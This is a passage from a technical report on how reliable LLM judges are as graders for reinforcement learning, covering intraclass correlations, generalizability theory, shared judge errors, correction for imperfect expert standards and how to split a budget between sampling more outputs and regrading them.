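The standard calculation is a one-way analysis of variance. Suppose each of n outputs is graded k times. The calculation compares two mean squares:

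between outputs: MSB = k × sum of (output's mean score − overall mean)² / (n − 1)

within outputs: MSW = sum of (score − output's mean score)² / (n(k − 1))

The scores of a single output differ only through error, so MSW estimates var(E). The outputs' mean scores differ through both quality and leftover error, and MSB estimates var(E) + k × var(Q). Solving for the two variances gives

**λ = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)**

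This is the one-way intraclass correlation. For two gradings it is close to the ordinary correlation between them, but it doesn't depend on which grading comes first.

The report's first table gives an example, with eight answers each graded twice. The sum for MSB is 24 and the sum for MSW is 8. Dividing both sums by eight makes the table's variances exact and gives mean squares of 3 and 1. Then var(Q) = (3 − 1)/2 = 1, var(E) = 1 and λ = (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. In a real study, the answers would be a sample from many possible ones, so the sum for MSB would be divided by seven, and the estimate of λ would be 0.55.

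With many prompts, the calculation needs one more level. The table shows the expected mean squares for the earlier example with 100 prompts, eight outputs per prompt and two gradings per output. Each mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom.

| Source of variation | Degrees of freedom | What the mean square estimates | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between prompts | 99 | var(E) + 2 × within-prompt var(Q) + 16 × between-prompt variance | 65.5 |
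| Between outputs to one prompt | 700 | var(E) + 2 × within-prompt var(Q) | 1.5 |
| Between gradings of one output | 800 | var(E) | 0.5 |

The last two rows give a within-prompt λ of (1.5 − 0.5)/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The first row is needed only for the pooled figure. It is best to add up the sums of squares over all prompts before dividing, because a separate λ for each prompt would rest on very few outputs. Many of those separate values would be negative, which happens whenever MSB is smaller than MSW. Researchers commonly set a negative variance estimate to zero.

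### How many outputs to grade

A single group is far too small. For the eight answers, the usual 95% interval, which assumes normal errors, runs from −0.14 to 0.89. With two gradings per output and many prompts, the standard error of λ is roughly

(1 − λ²) / √(number of prompts × (outputs per prompt − 1))

At λ = 0.5 and eight outputs per prompt, 30 prompts give a 95% interval of about ±0.10 and require 480 gradings, two per output. Halving the interval takes 120 prompts and 1,920 gradings.

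Is it better to grade more outputs or to grade each one more often? For a fixed number of gradings, the most precise estimate of λ comes from about 1 + 1/λ gradings per output, so three at λ = 0.5 and six at λ = 0.2. Beyond that, extra gradings are mostly wasted. Yagubyan's study had 50 gradings of each of 58 answers, and its estimate of 0.575 for one judge has an interval of roughly ±0.09. Even an unlimited number of gradings would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from having only 58 answers. Two gradings each of 1,450 answers would have cost the same and given about ±0.03. (Yagubyan also wanted to know how often the verdict flips on each question, which does take many repeats.)

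These intervals assume that errors are normally distributed and equally large on every prompt. A safer method is to bootstrap by drawing samples of whole prompts at random, with replacement, and measuring how much λ varies between samples. Landesberg draws 1,000 such samples for his own measures. Drawing individual outputs would make the interval too narrow, since outputs to the same prompt are not independent.

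It also helps to report the standard deviation of the error, which doesn't depend on how varied the outputs are. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) multiplies it by 1.96 × √2 to get the limit within which two gradings of the same work will agree 95% of the time. In the running example, var(E) = 0.5, so this limit is 1.96 points. A developer can compare it directly with the gaps between scores in a group.

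### More than one judge

When several judges grade the same outputs, the error has more than one source. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the analysis of variance to this case. For outputs to one prompt, it writes each score as a sum:

score = mean + output + judge + output-by-judge + residual

The output term is the quality judges generally agree on, and the judge term is a judge's overall severity. The output-by-judge term is a judge's particular liking for one output over another, and the residual is what changes when the same judge grades the same output again. Suppose the variances of these terms are, in that order, 0.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The reliability of a single grading depends on the design.

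| Second grading | Variance counted as quality | Variance counted as error | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge again | 0.5 + 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| One different judge for the whole group | 0.5 | 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.50 |
| A judge drawn afresh for each output | 0.5 | 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 | 0.25 |

The first row counts the judge's own tastes as quality, so rerunning a judge can make it look better than it is. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls coefficients like the one in the second row relative reliability and those like the one in the third row absolute reliability.

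Most papers report one of the intraclass correlations that Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss catalogued in 1979. In ICC(1,1), each output has its own graders, so severity can't be separated from other error. In ICC(2,1), the same graders score every output, and severity counts as error. ICC(3,1) uses the same data but doesn't count severity as error. With the variances above, the first two are 0.25 and the third is 0.50. If the second number in the parentheses is k instead of 1, the coefficient describes the average of k gradings, which is always more reliable than one. When the graders are reruns of a single judge, none is systematically more severe than the others, so the three forms give nearly the same value.

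Separating the output-by-judge term from the residual requires each judge to grade each output at least twice. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) notes that the size of the noise can't be determined from one run per judge. In the example, a single run would combine the 0.3 and the 0.2 into 0.5. This combined value is enough for the last two rows of the table but not for the first.

Researchers also have to say what they are trying to tell apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* compares AI systems, while *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) compares 30 writers across several writing tasks. In training, the grader has to tell apart outputs to the same prompt.

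### Why a judge's severity drops out

A judge's overall severity shifts every score in a group equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison between outputs. This holds even if the judge is harsh on one prompt and lenient on the next, as long as the same judge grades the whole group. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates a judge's offset on a prompt from errors that depend on the output, because only those errors can change which output wins.

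Judges' severity affects the comparison between outputs again if different judges grade outputs in the same group. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating judges when scoring a benchmark, because their offsets then cancel in the average. Rotating them within a GRPO group would instead add the offsets to the differences between outputs. For Qwen's answers on MT-Bench, the variance in severity between judges was 0.95, more than three times the estimated variance between answers to the same question.

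The variance shares from benchmark research therefore don't carry over to training. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, differences in severity between three judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while rerun noise made up less than 0.5% because it had been averaged over many gradings. When scores are compared within a group graded by one judge, severity contributes nothing and rerun noise enters every score in full.

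### What researchers have measured

Yagubyan's study is the most thorough test of rerun noise. It used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two judges scored every answer 50 times on a ten-point scale, at temperature 1. The intraclass correlation was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both figures are pooled across questions. (The paper also reports that 44.7% of the variance was "within-question" noise, but this means variation between gradings of the same answer. It doesn't refer to differences between answers.)

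The within-question reliability was probably much lower. The two answers to a question differed in average score by 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, while the error variance of a single grading was about 0.36. If the gaps are roughly normal, these figures imply a within-question reliability between 0.05 and 0.2. Yagubyan chose the answers to be similar in quality, which makes this a hard test, but training creates similar conditions when a model's outputs become more alike.

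The judges also compared the two answers directly, 50 times per question, with the order shuffled. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that question. For each judge, about half of the questions had few or no dissenting verdicts, while 8 of the 29 had more than 20%. At temperature 0, the average dissent rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Other rerun studies have found much higher values. One of them, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), had three models mark the same student work five times. All the coefficients in this table are pooled.

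| Study | Material | Gradings of each | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 58 answers to 29 questions | 50 | 0.58 and 0.77 |
| *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* | Discussion messages, totalled for 1,169 individuals | 3 | 0.93 |
| *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* | Model answers, rated for misalignment | 3 | 0.98 |
| *Explain Your Code* | 50 exam transcripts | 5 | 0.98 |
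| *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* | Student assignments | 5 | 0.97 to over 0.99 |

Part of the difference comes from the material being graded. Students' work ranges from poor to excellent, whereas Yagubyan's answers averaged above 9 out of 10. A developer can't use any of these numbers to determine what λ would be for eight samples from one model.

Within-prompt figures are less common. Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, studied handwritten answers to a single physics problem. Reliability was 0.94 among four instructors and 0.90 to 0.92 with GPT-4o added as a fifth grader. The researchers had deliberately picked strong, middling and weak answers, which raises these figures. Agreement was often lower among the middling answers alone.

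Zhu and colleagues report variances from which both figures can be calculated for the same data. In the table, the replicate is a second grading of the whole group by a different judge. MindEval is a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations.

| Model that wrote the answers | MT-Bench, pooled | MT-Bench, within prompt | MindEval, pooled | MindEval, within prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
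| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The gap is wide on MT-Bench, where the questions differ greatly in difficulty, and narrower on MindEval, where they don't. The within-prompt values are too low, though, because the analysis includes a judge's harshness on particular prompts in the residual, even though that harshness can't affect comparisons within a prompt. This inflates the error and lowers the estimated variance between answers, so the zeros don't mean that the judges could see no differences. The judges were the same five models, including the small Qwen model, and a developer who chose only strong judges might find less disagreement.

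High agreement on individual verdicts can be misleading too. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge check ten solutions against a rubric ten times each and found that 98.3% of repeated verdicts agreed. But a reward adds up many verdicts, and training uses only the differences between rewards. Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each criterion and found 94.9% agreement. When they turned the verdicts into point totals, a quarter of the output pairs were tied, and only 70.6% of the rest kept their order from one set of verdicts to another. In the groups they examined, more than half of the criteria had the same verdict for every output and so couldn't affect the ranking. The ranking depended on the other criteria, and agreement was lower, at 88.9%, on those that outputs sometimes met and sometimes missed.

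## What a reliability coefficient does not show

Even a correctly calculated within-prompt coefficient can overstate the training signal, because regrading counts persistent errors as quality.

To see how much this matters, split the grading error into a persistent part B and a random part E, so that S = Q + B + E. If the three parts are unrelated, then

corr(S₁, S₂) = (var(Q) + var(B)) / (var(Q) + var(B) + var(E))

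corr(S, Q) = √(var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(B) + var(E)))

The square root of the regrading coefficient is only an upper limit on validity, the correlation between scores and true quality. Suppose the variances within a prompt are 0.5 for Q, 0.4 for B and 0.1 for E. Two gradings then correlate at 0.9, but only half of the score variance comes from true quality. Scores therefore correlate with true quality at √0.5 = 0.71, and best-of-8 gains 1.01 standard deviations of true quality. A developer who took 0.9 for λ would expect a correlation of √0.9 = 0.95 and a gain of 1.35.

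### Judges that repeat their mistakes

A judge run without sampling randomness can be almost perfectly consistent and still judge badly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges at temperature 0. On MT-Bench, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It also chose the answer in one of the two positions 69% of the time, although every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answers with objectively correct labels, it had the third-lowest agreement with the labels of the 21 judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.289 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

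The rubric judge whose repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time shows a milder version of the problem. If its only errors were random flips, that agreement rate would imply an error rate of about 0.9%. But *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* reports that the judge agreed with two of the paper's own researchers on only 89.3% of the 664 rubric items they annotated. Random flips could therefore explain less than a tenth of the disagreements. The rest are persistent errors by the judge or mistakes by the annotators.

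The most detailed evidence comes from an essay-grading study, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which fixed its hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting data. Twelve LLM judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge graded each of its essays at least three times at temperature 0.7.

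Nine judges needed only one grading to score consistently (a reliability of 0.8), and the other three needed two. In the Portuguese scores, 56.7% of the variance came from differences between essays on the same topic that the judges agreed about, 14.3% from particular judges' views of particular essays, and only 7.8% from variation between gradings. The rest came mostly from differences in severity. These shares imply that two gradings by the same judge of essays on one topic correlate at about 0.90.

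The judges' correlations with the human scores were much lower, between 0.47 and 0.56. These correlations already use the average of three gradings, so averaging more would remove little noise. Given the same variance shares, an unlimited number of gradings would raise a correlation of 0.52 only to about 0.53.

Imprecise human scores also lower these correlations, and the Portuguese essays had only one human score each. Two trained raters scored each English essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the judges' errors with the typical difference between the raters. When three gradings were averaged, the best judge was closer to the human scores than the raters were to each other on one set of essays, but further away on the other three. Sunkavalli concludes that repeating the grading makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

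Some of that bias would be harmless in training, because a judge's overall severity cancels when the same judge grades the whole group. The judges' average scores for the same Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 human-scored essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the error therefore varied from essay to essay, and such errors can change which output scores highest.

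Editing the answers is another way to separate consistency from validity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged and change it when a small edit does. Judges that scored 0.945 on the first requirement scored only 0.319 on the second. A judge that always gave the same verdict would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

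### Coefficients that depend on the answers

Some reliability coefficients don't require regrading at all. When a judge marks each answer against a checklist, a developer can ask whether the items on the list rank the answers consistently. The usual measure for yes/no items is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. For K items, with pⱼ the share of answers that pass item j,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / variance of the total scores)

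If passing one item is unrelated to passing another, the variance of the totals equals the sum in the numerator and KR-20 is 0. If some answers pass nearly every item and others pass almost none, the totals spread out and the coefficient rises. The formula includes neither a second grading nor a correct verdict, so it can't separate the effect of the judge's errors from the effect of the mix of answers.

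*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* demonstrates this with short answers to science questions, each built from a random subset of ten points so that the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which points each answer contained. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts.

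The error-free value is low because the points were included at random. An answer that contained one point was only slightly more likely to contain another, and the average correlation between items was 0.098. With ten items, that gives a reliability coefficient of 10 × 0.098 / (1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52, even with a perfect judge.

The near-perfect match is partly luck. The judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, and independent errors at its measured rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47. But the errors clustered within answers and questions, which spread out the totals and brought the coefficient back up. In simulations with the same error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

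Regrading coefficients also depend on how varied the answers are, but an error-free grader gets a regrading coefficient of 1 whenever the answers differ at all. The same grader's KR-20 can be 0.52 or lower. So if a model's outputs become more alike during training, KR-20 can fall even though the grader makes no mistakes and the developer loses no signal to error.

The paper's other two warnings concern statistics that look like the accuracy of a pass/fail decision. In the dependability index, Φ(λ), λ is the pass mark, not reliability. The index is a ratio of average squared distances from the pass mark, not the probability that a decision is right. Livingston–Lewis accuracy is a probability, but it treats the checklist as a sample from a longer list of possible items and estimates how often an answer would get the same result on the full list. Even a grader that makes no errors therefore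 gets less than a perfect score on both statistics.

| Pass mark (out of 10) | Judge's actual accuracy | Φ(λ), judge | Φ(λ), error-free grader | Livingston–Lewis, judge | Livingston–Lewis, error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

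At the two lower pass marks, the faulty judge did better than the error-free grader on both statistics. The judge was lenient by about half a point, which moved the average total further above these pass marks and left fewer answers close to them.

The judge's error rates are far more useful. It accepted 10.4% of the points that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so J for a single checklist item is about 0.9. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which items to rewrite. But calculating these figures requires knowing the correct verdicts.

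### Judges that share mistakes

A developer who has no correct verdicts to check against might compare one judge with another. This exposes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors they share. Judges learn from similar text and preference data, and Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that they may agree "for the same wrong reason". In their tests, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on 23% of items drawn from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

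More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56 on average. Five smaller open models judging the same pairs were right about two-thirds of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20 on average.

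Shared errors make judges look more accurate than they are. Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would disagree on 14.7% of pairs if their errors were independent, but on only 6.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.56. A developer who assumed independence and solved 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.065 would estimate an error rate of 3.4% for each judge, less than half the true rate.

Even unanimous verdicts can be weak evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and on those they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the mismatches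 may be defensible readings.

Using a newer or larger version of a judge does not remove the problem either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax, running each judge repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The correlation between errors on repeated runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with the majority of five votes. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

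### Grading a subset to a trusted standard

Collecting more grades from the same judges doesn't solve any of these problems. The developer needs a trusted standard, such as grades from experts with enough time to check every step, or results from a test suite too slow to run during training. Grading every output this way would be impractical, but grading a subset is enough to estimate how often the training grader is wrong. The subset should contain several outputs per prompt, sampled from the current model as they would be in training.

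For a pass/fail grader, the developer counts the bad outputs the grader passed and the good ones it failed. Estimating a false positive rate of about 0.1 to within ±0.03 takes roughly 400 independently sampled bad outputs, and somewhat more if errors cluster by prompt. Good outputs may be scarce on hard prompts. If the developer checks equal numbers of passes and fails for this reason, the estimated error rates will be badly distorted unless the developer corrects for the sampling.

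The earlier grader, with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, shows why. On the hardest prompt, it passed 135 of 1,000 outputs, of which 95 were bad, and failed 865, of which 855 were bad. If the developer checks 100 passes and 100 fails, about 70 of the passes and 99 of the fails will be bad. Dividing the 70 bad passes by the 169 bad outputs in the sample gives an apparent FPR of 41%. Weighting the passes by 0.135 and the fails by 0.865, their shares of all outputs, brings the estimate back to 10%.

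For numerical scores, the developer subtracts each prompt's mean from both sets of scores and correlates the remainders. If the scores are roughly normal and the standard is accurate, this within-prompt correlation equals the share of the possible best-of-n gain achieved by selecting with the grader. In Landesberg's data, the correlation was 0.27 and the share was 21%, which roughly fits this rule.

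Ties may explain some of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave tied scores to about two-thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. When Landesberg had it compare two answers directly, the share of the possible best-of-2 gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%, though the set included some very easy pairs. A developer should check how often scores tie before concluding that a judge can't tell the answers apart.

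The estimates also need repeating when the judge changes. In Sunkavalli's study, switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average Portuguese essay score by 133 points. That shift alone would cancel out within a group, but agreement with the human scores also changed measurably in four of the five version changes tested.

### Correcting for an imperfect standard

Experts make mistakes too, which can make a good grader look bad. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are good, and the experts misjudge 5% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones. On average, they will label 95 outputs as good, and half of those labels will be wrong. An error-free grader would fail the mislabeled half and appear to have an FNR of 50%.

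*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of judges that rate AI's usefulness in different occupations, estimated an extremely low reliability of 0.093 for workers' average ratings of each occupation. Under the classical assumptions, even a perfect judge could correlate with those averages at no more than √0.093, or about 0.30.

Spearman's correction removes this effect if the errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if a judge's scores correlate with experts' scores at 0.6 within prompts, and the within-prompt reliabilities are 0.8 for the judge and 0.6 for the experts, the corrected correlation is 0.6 / √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.87.

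This number is wrong for predicting the training signal from single gradings, because it removes the judge's random error as well as the experts', and training still has to use the judge's noisy scores. To estimate how well one score tracks true quality, the developer should correct only for the experts' error, which gives 0.6 / √0.6 = 0.77. The choice affects the predicted gain from best-of-8, shown here in standard deviations of true quality.

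| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with true quality | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reliability alone (√0.8) | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| Observed correlation, uncorrected | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Corrected for the experts' error | 0.77 | 1.10 |
| Corrected for both, as if averaging endless gradings by the judge | 0.87 | 1.23 |

The third row applies when the judge grades each output once. The fourth row gives the highest value that repeated grading could achieve. Since 0.87² is about 0.75, roughly a quarter of the variance in the judge's stable preferences is persistent error.

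On one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets, the two trained raters correlated at 0.62, and the best judge correlated with one of them at 0.69. Correcting for the rater's error raises this to 0.69 / √0.62 = 0.88, compared with √0.62 = 0.79 for a single human rater. The judge therefore probably tracked what the raters had in common better than either rater did. The correction also works for pass/fail verdicts, as long as the grader's mistakes are independent of the experts' among items of the same true quality.

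Corrected correlations can be very imprecise, because they combine the sampling errors of three estimates. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and got corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Using all the available gradings helps reduce this imprecision. Two gradings from the judge and two from the experts give four judge-expert correlations, and the developer can use their geometric mean as the observed correlation, as in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*. The developer should also bootstrap whole prompts to get an interval for the corrected value.

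A larger sample doesn't help if the judge and the experts make the same mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the observed correlation rises, and dividing by the reliabilities raises it further. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error and its estimation* gives a version of the correction for correlated errors, but using it requires knowing how strongly the errors are correlated. A second language model is therefore a poor standard for checking the first, and so are experts who have seen the judge's score before giving their own.

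## More outputs or more grades per output

A developer with a noisy grader can sample more outputs to increase the chance of getting a better one, or grade each output several times and average the grades to identify the best one more reliably. On a fixed budget, doing more of one means doing less of the other. The right split depends on how reliable the grader is, how much each output costs, and whether errors change or repeat when the same output is graded again.

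### What averaging does to reliability

Suppose a grader scores an output k times and the developer averages the scores. True quality is the same every time, so its variance stays at var(Q). If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is var(E)/k. The reliability of the average is then

λ_k = var(Q) / (var(Q) + var(E)/k)

Dividing the top and bottom by var(Q) + var(E) turns this into λ / (λ + (1 − λ)/k), and multiplying both by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

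**λ_k = kλ / (1 + (k − 1)λ)**

A grader with λ = 0.5 reaches 0.67 with two gradings, 0.80 with four and 0.90 with nine. Getting to 0.95 takes 19.

A developer can solve the formula for k to find how many gradings per output a target reliability requires. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, uses it to plan human ratings. In an earlier collection of 11,075 drawings, a single rating of creativity had a reliability of 0.39. Five ratings per drawing would meet the benchmark's minimum reliability of 0.75. Eight ratings, the median in that collection, give 0.84.

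*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) points out that a correction must use the reliability for the same number of gradings as the score it corrects. Published coefficients often describe the average of several gradings, so they may need converting first. If the average of two gradings has reliability λ₂, a single grading has reliability λ = λ₂/(2 − λ₂), so a reported 0.80 becomes 0.67.

### Sixteen grades for one prompt

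The expected gain from best-of-n is i × √λ × sd(Q), where i is how far above the mean the top score is expected to be, in standard deviations. When each output is graded k times, λ_k replaces λ. Suppose the developer can generate any number of outputs but can collect only 16 grades per prompt. The table gives the expected gain in units of sd(Q).

| Design | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
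|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 outputs, graded once | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 8 outputs, graded twice | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| 4 outputs, graded four times | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 2 outputs, graded eight times | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Grading eight outputs twice each beats grading 16 once only when λ is below about 0.30, and the advantage is small, at 2% when λ = 0.25 and 9% when λ = 0.1. Yagubyan's data implied a λ of 0.05 to 0.2 for answers to the same question.

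Grading each output more than once becomes more worthwhile as the grading budget grows, because each doubling of the number of outputs adds less to i. With 64 grades and λ = 0.5, grading 64 outputs once each gives a gain of 1.66, while grading 32 outputs twice each gives 1.69.

In one experiment with language-model judges, the gain grew with n about as the formula predicts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two judges pick the best of 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to 400 medical and scientific questions, and a stronger model scored the chosen answers. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40, a ratio of 2.2. The formula predicts a ratio of 2.16/1.03, or 2.1, for normal scores and a constant λ.

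The developer also doesn't have to grade every output equally often. In the first table of this report, regrading all eight answers and averaging each answer's two scores selects answer 2. Regrading only the four answers with the highest original scores also selects answer 2, with four fewer gradings. When the goal is instead to estimate every score accurately, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) argues that grading all outputs equally often wastes gradings if the judge is much noisier on some outputs than on others.

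### When training uses every output

The case for replicates is weaker with the plain policy gradient, because the benefit of additional outputs doesn't fade as it does in best-of-n. If ∇ log π is about as large for good outputs as for bad ones, the variance of an update from n outputs, each with k grades, is roughly proportional to

(var(Q) + var(E)/k) / n

If the number of grades is fixed at B but the number of outputs is not limited, n is B/k and the variance becomes (k × var(Q) + var(E))/B. Raising k can only increase this, so one grade per output is best, however unreliable the grader is. At λ = 0.25, grading half as many outputs twice each would raise the variance by 25%.

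In GRPO, shrinking groups to allow repeated grades of each output has another drawback. *MC-GRPO* (2026) finds that with only two or four outputs per prompt, the group mean is a noisy baseline and some advantages get the wrong sign. Using the median of a slightly larger sample as the baseline improved accuracy on GSM8K by up to 4.6 points with two outputs per prompt, and the gain shrank as groups grew.

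Studies of human annotation mostly favour the same split because they also average over many items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating n/2 documents twice. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), spreading labels over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) held the total at 2,500 ratings and found that the best split depended on the metric.

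### When outputs cost more than grades

Generating outputs usually uses some of the budget. Suppose generating one output uses as much as four gradings, and the budget per prompt is the equivalent of 80 gradings. Every row below uses exactly that budget.

| Design | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 outputs, graded once | 0.88 | 1.25 | 1.58 |
| 10 outputs, graded four times | 1.16 | 1.38 | 1.49 |
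| 8 outputs, graded six times | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 5 outputs, graded 12 times | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.15 |

When only grades counted toward the budget, one grade per output was best at λ = 0.5. Now that outputs count too, ten outputs with four grades each gain 10% more than 16 outputs with one grade each. At λ = 0.25 the improvement is 32%. One grade per output is still best only for the most reliable grader.

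For the policy gradient there is a simple rule. If an output costs c gradings, the total cost is n(c + k), and the variance for a given total cost is lowest at

k = √(c × (1 − λ)/λ)

With c = 4, that means two grades per output at λ = 0.5 and three or four at λ = 0.25. If an agent works for an hour on each attempt, an attempt might cost as much as 100 gradings, and ten grades per output would be worth paying for even at λ = 0.5.

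*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run with 6,400 outputs that used eight GPUs for an hour and cost $4.46 in fees for two judges. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, computing cost $16, so doubling the number of grades would have added about a fifth to the bill. With GPT-4o as the only judge, the fees were $18.42.

Using a faster judge can also be better than collecting more grades from a slower one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes out its verdicts with a classifier built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Judging took 2.33 hours with the classifier and 24.98 hours with the larger judge, and the model trained on the classifier's scores did better on a science test (0.643 against 0.594).

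Sometimes the data already contain replicates. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to answer requests for recommendations on Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people had replied to each request. The standard method scores a group of eight generated lists against one person's reply, picked at random. On the film data, 55% of these comparisons gave all eight lists the same score, which provides no training signal. Counting a film as correct if any of the repliers had named it reduced that share to 12%.

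Across ten combinations of model and dataset, pooling the replies matched the standard method's 2,000-step validation result in 25% to 53% of the steps. At 2,000 steps, the three smallest Qwen models led by about 1.5 points on the film test, but when training continued until neither method improved, their leads were only 0.14, 0.83 and 0.08 points. This fits the view that random error mostly slows training down. (Pooling also changes the standard slightly, because a title that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named.)

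### Majority votes

For pass/fail verdicts, the usual way to combine grades is a majority vote. Take three independent graders, each with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2. A bad output passes only if at least two of them pass it by mistake:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

By the same calculation, the majority of three graders fails a good output with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. J rises from 0.70 with one grader to 0.87 with three, and would reach 0.93 with five.

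Instead of taking a majority vote, the developer could score an output by the share of graders who pass it, pass it only if all three graders pass it, or fail it only if all three fail it. The table shows what fraction of the advantage gap between good and bad outputs remains in GRPO.

| Rule | 5% of outputs good | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Average of three verdicts | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
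| Majority of three | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Pass only if all three pass it | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Fail only if all three fail it | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A majority vote is a good default, but it does poorly on very easy prompts, where most failing grades are still mistakes. On those prompts, failing an output only when all three graders fail it keeps 0.77 of the gap, compared with 0.53 for the majority vote.

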